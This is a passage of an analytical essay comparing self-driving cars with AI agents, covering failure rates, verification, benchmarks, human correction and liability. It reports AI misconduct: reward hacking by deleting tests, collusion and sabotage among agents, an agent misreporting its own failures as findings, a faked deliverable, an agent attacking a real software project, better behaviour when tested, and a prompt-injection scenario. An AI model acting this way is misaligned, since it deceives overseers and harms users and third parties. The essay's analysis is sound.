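| Errors can't be undone | Sending payments, deleting records without a backup | Drafting text, editing code when old versions are kept |
| No time to stop and ask | Trading, live phone calls, defending a network under attack | Research, programming, bookkeeping |
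| Failure can kill | Running a chemical plant, setting drug doses | Most office work |
| The worst dangers are rare and varied | Anything that deals with the public | Repetitive work in a fixed format |
| The road is open to everyone | Browsing the web, answering email | Work in a sealed-off computer |
| Humans are already very reliable | Payroll, air traffic control | Writing new software |

### The difficulties of driving, applied to agents

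Most agent work does no harm until a single action, such as sending, paying, publishing or deleting. Developers can let an agent draft 50 emails on its own and stop it only before it sends them. Driving has no such point, because every turn of the wheel takes effect at once. If agents ask for approval only before those actions, people also get fewer requests, which may help them stay attentive, since Anthropic's testers were more likely to approve the planted command late in a session.

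An AI agent that runs into a problem can usually wait for an answer, though this delays the task. Speed seems to matter a great deal to how hard a vehicle is to automate. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed to Starship's delivery robots, which travel along pavements. By the company's count, they had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, more than a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. They cross many of the same streets as a robotaxi, but at walking pace they can stop when they run into a problem. The count doesn't show how often staff had to rescue them.

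How many nines a job needs depends largely on how much a failure costs. If a company can accept an average loss of *L* per task and each failure costs *C*, the highest failure rate it can accept is *L*/*C*. If *L* is $1, an agent that handles refunds, where a mistake costs $100, can fail once in 100 tasks. An agent that moves $1 million at a time, and would lose all of it in a failure, can fail only once in a million tasks, which takes four more nines. At the pace of Ord's first model, about one nine a year, the same line of agents would be ready for this job four years after the refund job. Driving is near the demanding end of this range because failures can kill people, and most office work is far below it.

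Agents share the problem of rare events, and theirs is probably worse. An agent may be asked to prepare a tax return and then move a database, so its developers can't accumulate experience on a single task as a robotaxi fleet does in a single city. They can restrict the agent to a narrow domain, but much of its appeal is that it can do many kinds of work.

Human performance often sets a lower standard for AI agents than for self-driving cars, since even the skilled people METR tested failed many of its longer tasks. But an unsupervised agent replaces the reviewer as well as the worker. Its mistakes should therefore be compared with those that remain after a team has checked its work, which can be a much higher standard.

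### Where agents have the harder job

Few road users try to make a car fail, although protesters have stopped driverless cars with traffic cones. An agent that reads web pages or email takes in text from strangers, some of whom may have written it to trick the agent. The usual statistics, such as the 3/*N* rule, assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker deliberately makes them different. Suppose an odd phrasing that would turn up by chance once in a million messages makes an agent hand over a customer's file. A test on 100,000 ordinary messages would have only about a 10% chance of including it. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can send it a thousand times in an afternoon, to every company that uses the same model.

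Agents may also pursue aims that their users didn't intend. In "reward hacking", an agent scores well without doing the task, for instance by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of current agents, along with confabulation (making things up). Its experiments on groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and it warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad results for the group. Driving software can also optimize for the wrong thing, but it can only steer and change speed, while a coding agent often has access to the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

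Errors also have longer to build up in an agent's work. A driver's small misjudgement usually leads to a correction or a crash within seconds, but an agent can base a week of work on a wrong assumption it made in the first hour. Zhao's analysis left it unclear whether agents' failure rates generally rise during a task. Either way, frequent checks would limit the damage, provided someone can check that kind of work.

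### What a good check changes

The best predictor of whether an agent can work alone is probably whether someone can test its results easily and reliably before they take effect. With a perfect test, an unreliable agent can produce reliable work by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts therefore has a 99% chance of succeeding within 44 attempts, and the test rejects every wrong answer. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails, but then no result is accepted, which is usually better than accepting a wrong one.

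Mathematics has a nearly perfect test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean.

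In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was about 43.1 million lines long.

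Without a checker, agents could get only about one line in 62 million wrong if they were to have even a 50% chance of writing all 43.1 million lines without a mistake. Mistakes per line would have to be nearly as rare as deaths per mile on American roads. With Lean checking the proof, the agents could make any number of mistakes, provided that they eventually found something that passed. The human authors had not met the no-mistake standard either. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe one of them as an issue in a published argument for an important theorem, which they avoided by taking another route.

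The length of a formal proof now has almost no effect on whether it can be trusted. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The short version is easier to learn from, but the long one was also easy to check by computer.

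Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof without a researcher steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. Removing the researcher turned out to be a small last step here, but the agents had considerable help, starting with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They also ran on a newer model, so the faster time doesn't show that the researcher had slowed the first team down.

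Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement fits on one line. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, because the statement refers to 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and people have to check that the Lean version describes the right ones.

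A correct proof also isn't evidence that the agents behaved well while writing it. Anthropic handled their behavior separately. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second system reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

Most other checks let more errors through. Ordinary software tests, for example, cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time, and its tests pass every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If it keeps trying until something passes, 31% of the answers it delivers will be wrong. A reward-hacking agent would do worse, because it would look for wrong answers that pass. Good tests also can't make an agent able to do a task that is beyond it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's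 agents now finish, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

Driving has only weak checks of this sort. Waymo's checking layer can reject a path that breaks a traffic law, but a car can't try a maneuver in real traffic and undo it if it goes badly.

### Work that nobody can easily check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and the gap can widen even while AI gets better at both kinds of task.

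One likely reason for the gap is the training method. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it works best where a computer can check for success, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where judging the result may take a year and experts may disagree. When Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

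The most detailed evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

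Early decisions caused many of the agents' problems. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, after testing ideas on data sets that were too small, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents did get some feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An agent whose Lean proof fails gets an error at a particular line, but an agent told that its experiments don't answer the question still has to work out which experiment to run instead. Both papers also broke a strict length limit, which a program could have checked without any judgement.

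Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the result may be out of date.

Agents can also finish some long, untidy jobs in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. Unlike a research question, though, this job had a definite end, which came when Apple accepted the app.

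Open-ended work, like driving, is hard to check beforehand. But a bad research paper does little harm beyond wasting the reader's time, so a company can let an agent write papers unsupervised long before it writes them well. The last step is likely to be longest for work where mistakes are both hard to catch and seriously harmful, such as negotiating a merger or deciding how to treat a patient. Premise 5 holds best for that kind of work.

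### Why forecasts of cars and AI went wrong in opposite directions

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. That April, he put the probability at 60%. Looking back, he thought that 30–40% would have been reasonable and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. In the comments, he gave a new median of about two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest US cities. That looks roughly right, since Waymo was operating in 11 cities by June 2026.

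He wrote that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expected that to be true throughout machine learning. But he thought it was a mistake to conclude from one example that reliability would hold back AI in general. He gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. By November 2026 he was warning that superhuman AI researchers might arrive much sooner, possibly within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*.

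A commenter under the post drew a more cautious lesson from cars, which was that developers often solve the problem everyone is watching, then find a series of smaller ones. The commenter saw "a huge gap" between full autonomy and assistance under human supervision, and expected AI to spread as an assistant long before it could replace a worker. *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars*, an older essay in MIT Sloan Management Review, also predicted assistance rather than replacement, though it noted that knowledge work needs little physical control and carries less risk. Coding agents did arrive as supervised assistants, so both were right about the order, but neither said how long full autonomy would take to follow.

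Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
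| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
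| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

These results are consistent with the record on cars, because the two sets of forecasts were about different things. The first five rows concern what AI can do or what people will pay for it, and those forecasts could all come true while people still supervised the AI. A car that improved from failing on 10% of trips to failing on 1% would have scored much better on a benchmark and still needed a driver. Revenue can also come before supervision ends, because people pay for coding agents that they still supervise, whereas a robotaxi that needs a driver saves no wages. The forecasts in the last row are the closest to deployment, and they held up, though predicting little change over 18 months is fairly safe.

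The benchmarks also favour work that a computer can mark, which is where training has helped most. Todd admits to expecting a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap was small. That is some reason to doubt that the gap is large elsewhere. But new proofs can be checked as easily as old ones, so the result doesn't show that the gap will also be small in research where a computer can't check the answers.

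A short period can mislead too. The distance Waymo's cars drove between interventions quadrupled from 2015 to 2016, then rose by only a tenth the following year. Someone who judged forecasts about self-driving cars at the end of 2016 might have concluded that the pessimists were wrong.

Christiano noted in 2023 that insiders' views also differed between the two fields. The three people he had asked who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy to give even odds of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30% forecast for 2033 was too low. That counts against seeing self-driving cars as simply a case of experts promising too much.

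Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capability. They mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, doubts that any laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work. Agents may meet less of this resistance at first. Waymo needed a state's permission to carry passengers without a driver, but an office manager can often let an agent run unsupervised by changing a setting, even if no one has measured how often the agent fails.

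## What would show a similar jump for AI agents

The date when an office stops supervising an agent is poor evidence that the agent was ready. It would be better to check whether specific measurements keep up with agents' general progress or fall behind it. If agents resemble cars in the way premise 5 suggests, their scores will keep improving, but the failures that matter will take much longer to become rare than we would expect from those scores.

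| Measurement | A jump would look like | Smooth progress would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons | The 50% horizon grows while the 99% horizon stalls | Both grow at a similar pace |
| Accepted work | Test scores rise but people keep rejecting the work | Acceptance follows the scores predictably |
| Human help | Corrections stay as frequent on the same kind of work | Corrections become steadily rarer |
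| Consistency | Average scores rise but repeated runs still differ | Both improve together |
| Harm when nobody steps in | Harmful acts persist as agents become more capable | Harmful acts become rarer at a steady rate |
| Liability | Nobody will cover agents' errors, however good the scores | Cover gets cheaper as claims fall |

### Horizons at high success rates

The 50% horizon has grown roughly as forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she felt that forecast was much too conservative, but in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. METR had added harder tasks in between, so the close match may be partly luck.

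The 80% horizon seems to be growing at least as fast as the 50% horizon. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and by Todd's count the best model had reached three hours by April 2026. That is a doubling about every 2.8 months, compared with the 3.6 months METR reports for the 50% horizon. But METR doesn't publish the 99% horizon needed for this test.

The gap between the two horizons also depends on the curve METR fits. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to the same model, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would shrink by about two-thirds.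 A forecaster looking for a widening gap should therefore compare only horizons from the same tasks and the same kind of curve.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

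Measurement is getting harder because too few tasks are long enough to challenge the models. METR's earlier suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The time a person needs for a task may also be becoming a worse unit of measurement, since models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimization.

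Showing 99.9% success would cost even more because it would require 3,000 eight-hour tasks. Two human attempts at each task would take 48,000 hours and cost about $15 million at the same hourly rate. That is a lot for a non-profit like METR, but not for the companies that sell the agents.

The best evidence of a jump comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, as we would expect if there were a jump.

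Naam's most dramatic comparison probably overstates the gap. It compares an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. But two months later, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at only 50% success. If their horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of that, as it was for earlier models, it was 27 times OpenAI's figure.

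Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Under Ord's first model, its measured 80% horizon would then be almost four times shorter than if every request were possible. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all. The gap on any one date is therefore weak evidence, and the slower growth matters more if the mix of requests stayed the same.

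*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. This is another reason not to apply METR's doubling time to every kind of task.

### Work that people accept

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests.

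A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. That estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they would have merged only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Tentative evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores would support the idea of a jump in difficulty, but the agents dated from 2024 and 2025.

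The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the agent's work as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

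*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, on which the best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The success rate had risen sixfold in less than a year, but the failure rate had fallen only from 97.5% to 84.2%, or by about one-seventh. The failure rate is the figure that shows how much agents must still improve before clients can stop checking their work.

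Part of the improvement came from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI reviewed their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

The project also shows how a faulty measurement can create an apparent jump. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier models, which had succeeded on about 3% of projects. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects successful, while human evaluators rated 6.3% successful. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which an evaluator could see only by opening the model.

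Time horizons don't work on this index because agents succeeded at least as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Transcribing music, for example, is quick for a professional but still too hard for the agents. Nobody can therefore use Ord's formula to calculate when agents will be reliable at freelance work.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard.

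A simple model shows why acceptance can rise abruptly even when quality improves smoothly. Suppose a manager accepts a piece of work only if it meets all ten criteria, and an agent meets each criterion independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Work the manager accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who tracked only accepted work would see almost none for years and then a rapid increase, which tracking the criteria could have predicted. Epoch has seen a model reach acceptable quality on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually do this at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated the step and removed it from the test. That was sensible, but removing tasks that models have mastered makes the average score rise more slowly than the models improve.

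### How much people still do

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is one of the few published figures for the human share of real work. It fits either view because it counts a programmer who typed one sentence of guidance the same as one who rewrote half the code, and because company policy may have required some of the help.

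A series of such figures would be more useful, if people read it correctly. If the human share halved every year, it would fall from 88% to 44% in the first year, a large drop on a chart. It would take nearly ten years to reach one change in 1,000, and the last few halvings would be almost invisible on the same chart.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's November follow-up, agents working alone failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. The results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the agents still rely heavily on human direction, which makes them supervised systems. The type of work also matters, since agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen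 reported, but on far fewer of the complex coding tasks.

Companies have better data than they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

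### Consistency across repeated runs

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. METR runs each agent six times on every task. Suppose one agent always passes the same three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 75% chance of passing on each attempt at any task. Both average 75%, but the first would pass all six attempts on 75% of the tasks and the second on only 18%. Developers could leave only the first agent to work unsupervised, and only on the tasks it always passes.

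Princeton University researchers measured this kind of reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and checked whether agents gave the same results on repeated runs, coped with small changes to a task, could predict their own failures, and avoided severe errors. They found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

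That is evidence for a jump because it is a trend, not just a gap on one date. But the newest models in the study are most of a year old, and the study's measures don't directly give a failure rate for a particular job. METR could help by publishing the share of tasks that each model passes on all six attempts.

Other researchers use different measures, so their results are hard to combine. Lassiter and Bent found no standard set of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics and started one in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). One index in their survey gives an agent +1 for using the best tool and −1 for misusing one. An agent that used the best tool 19 times and then misused one to delete a customer database would score 0.9 out of 1.

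### Harm when nobody steps in

In July 2026 an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, acted maliciously towards a real software project outside the test. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute reported no harm, but a human supervisor should have stopped the agent.

The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was real and unrelated to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Asking an agent what it should do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

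Newer Claude models attacked less often, which could mean that progress is smooth. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Carmakers don't have this problem with crash-test dummies, because a car doesn't brake better when it detects one. If agents behave better when they detect a test, they could cause steadily less harm in tests but just as much in real use, and developers would find this out only after removing the supervisor.

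One incident isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the conditions were unusual. Small tests that find no harm don't help much either. A thousand runs without harm would only show that harm occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of runs, which could still mean almost 3,000 cases in a million. Developers could compare the rate of harm in tests with the rate that monitors find in ordinary use, and publish both.

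### Who pays for agents' mistakes

Zheng and colleagues advise companies never to give an agent more autonomy than they are prepared to take responsibility for. At the top of the paper's permission scale, a failure reflects on the organization that gave the agent that authority.

Courts may hold a company responsible even if it hasn't agreed to be. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a simple chatbot and a small sum, but the same reasoning could apply to an agent that issues refunds or signs orders.

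Businesses decide by contract who bears the loss when an agent makes an error. If a vendor advertises an agent as fully autonomous but makes the customer liable for everything it does, the customer is in much the same position as the driver of a Level 2 car. A vendor that promises to pay for errors has a reason to find out how often they happen.

Insurance prices could make that knowledge public. If an insurer charged 50 cents a task to cover errors that cost $1,000 each, and expected to make a profit, it must have expected fewer than one error in 2,000 tasks. Unlike a benchmark score, this estimate would cost the insurer money if it was too optimistic.

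When the Financial Times reported on the insurance market in November 2025, insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, while a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had launched to insure agents that met its standard. Exclusions don't prove that agents are unreliable, because insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate and risks that could hit thousands of customers at once because they all use the same model. Insurers would need to publish premiums and claims for the same kind of agent over several years to reveal a trend.

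### Results that would separate the two views

Most of these readings fit both views. Someone who expects smooth progress also expects good agents to need people for a while, so a large gap between scores and accepted work doesn't count against that view. A sudden change in permission or liability doesn't count against it either. The two views differ only over whether today's trends predict the last step, so a fair test needs a forecast made beforehand.

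The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best agent's odds of success rose about sevenfold, from one success per 39 failures to roughly one per five. If the odds keep rising at that pace, the best agent would reach these success rates on the following dates.

| Projects done at least as well as the professional | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Early 2027 |
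| 90% | Around the end of 2027 |
| 99% | Late 2028 |

Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and a year's delay would prove little. But if agents reached 50% on time and were still below 90% in 2031, getting from 50% to 90% would be taking much longer than earlier progress suggested. If they reached 90% on time, premise 5 would look weaker for freelance work.

The index has too few projects to settle the 99% row. Even a perfect score on all 240 would only rule out failure rates above about 1.25%. Evaluators might also reject some good work, just as the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes. Having the evaluators judge a second professional's work would show how high a score is realistic.

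The most informative trend would be an equivalent of Waymo's miles per intervention, but no AI company appears to publish one. Anthropic has published how often users interrupt Claude Code, but many of those interruptions weren't related to errors. A useful measure would track the number of tasks between corrections for one kind of work each year, and estimate how many corrections prevented harm. Agent developers can often check whether a correction prevented harm more reliably than Google could in simulation, because they can copy the files and the agent's state from just before the correction and let the copy continue without it on an isolated computer.

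### A fuller label than a level number

A useful label would include the failure rate, the domain and the amount of human help as well as the level. The figures below illustrate this with an imaginary agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

| Entry | Illustrative example |
| --- | --- |
| Level | C4 for capability, A3 for permission, on Zheng and colleagues' scales |
| Domain | Invoices under $5,000, in English, from known suppliers |
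| Work observed | 40,000 invoices in three months, with no change of software |
| Human help | Staff approve every payment and make one correction per 60 invoices |
| Harm prevented | In replays, 1 correction in 20 prevented a wrong payment |
| Supervisors' catch rate | Staff caught 90% of the errors that testers planted |
| Harm that got through | No wrong payments in a random audit of 3,000 invoices |
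| Getting stuck | The agent hands 4% of invoices back to staff |
| Fallback | The agent holds the payment and alerts the accounts team |
| Liability | The vendor refunds wrong payments |

These entries are enough to estimate how often the agent would make wrong payments without the staff. The staff prevent one wrong payment per 1,200 invoices (60 × 20). If they catch 90% of the agent's wrong payments, the agent alone would make one per 1,080 invoices. The audit gives a more cautious estimate because it shows only that the staff miss fewer than one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices. Adding those to the ones they prevent, the agent's own rate could be as high as one in 550.

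A company that could accept one wrong payment in 10,000 would therefore need the agent to cut its error rate about ninefold, a gain of nearly one nine of reliability. The agent would still be labeled "A3" if it made a wrong payment on every tenth invoice.

The form could understate the risk, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones and an attacker could send invoices unlike any in the sample. A vendor that filled it in alone could also choose a flattering definition of a correction, as companies testing cars in California could, so an outside auditor should choose the sample and check the replays. Few buyers will read ten rows, but the main result fits on one line: "A3, known suppliers' invoices under $5,000, about one wrong payment per 1,000 without staff."
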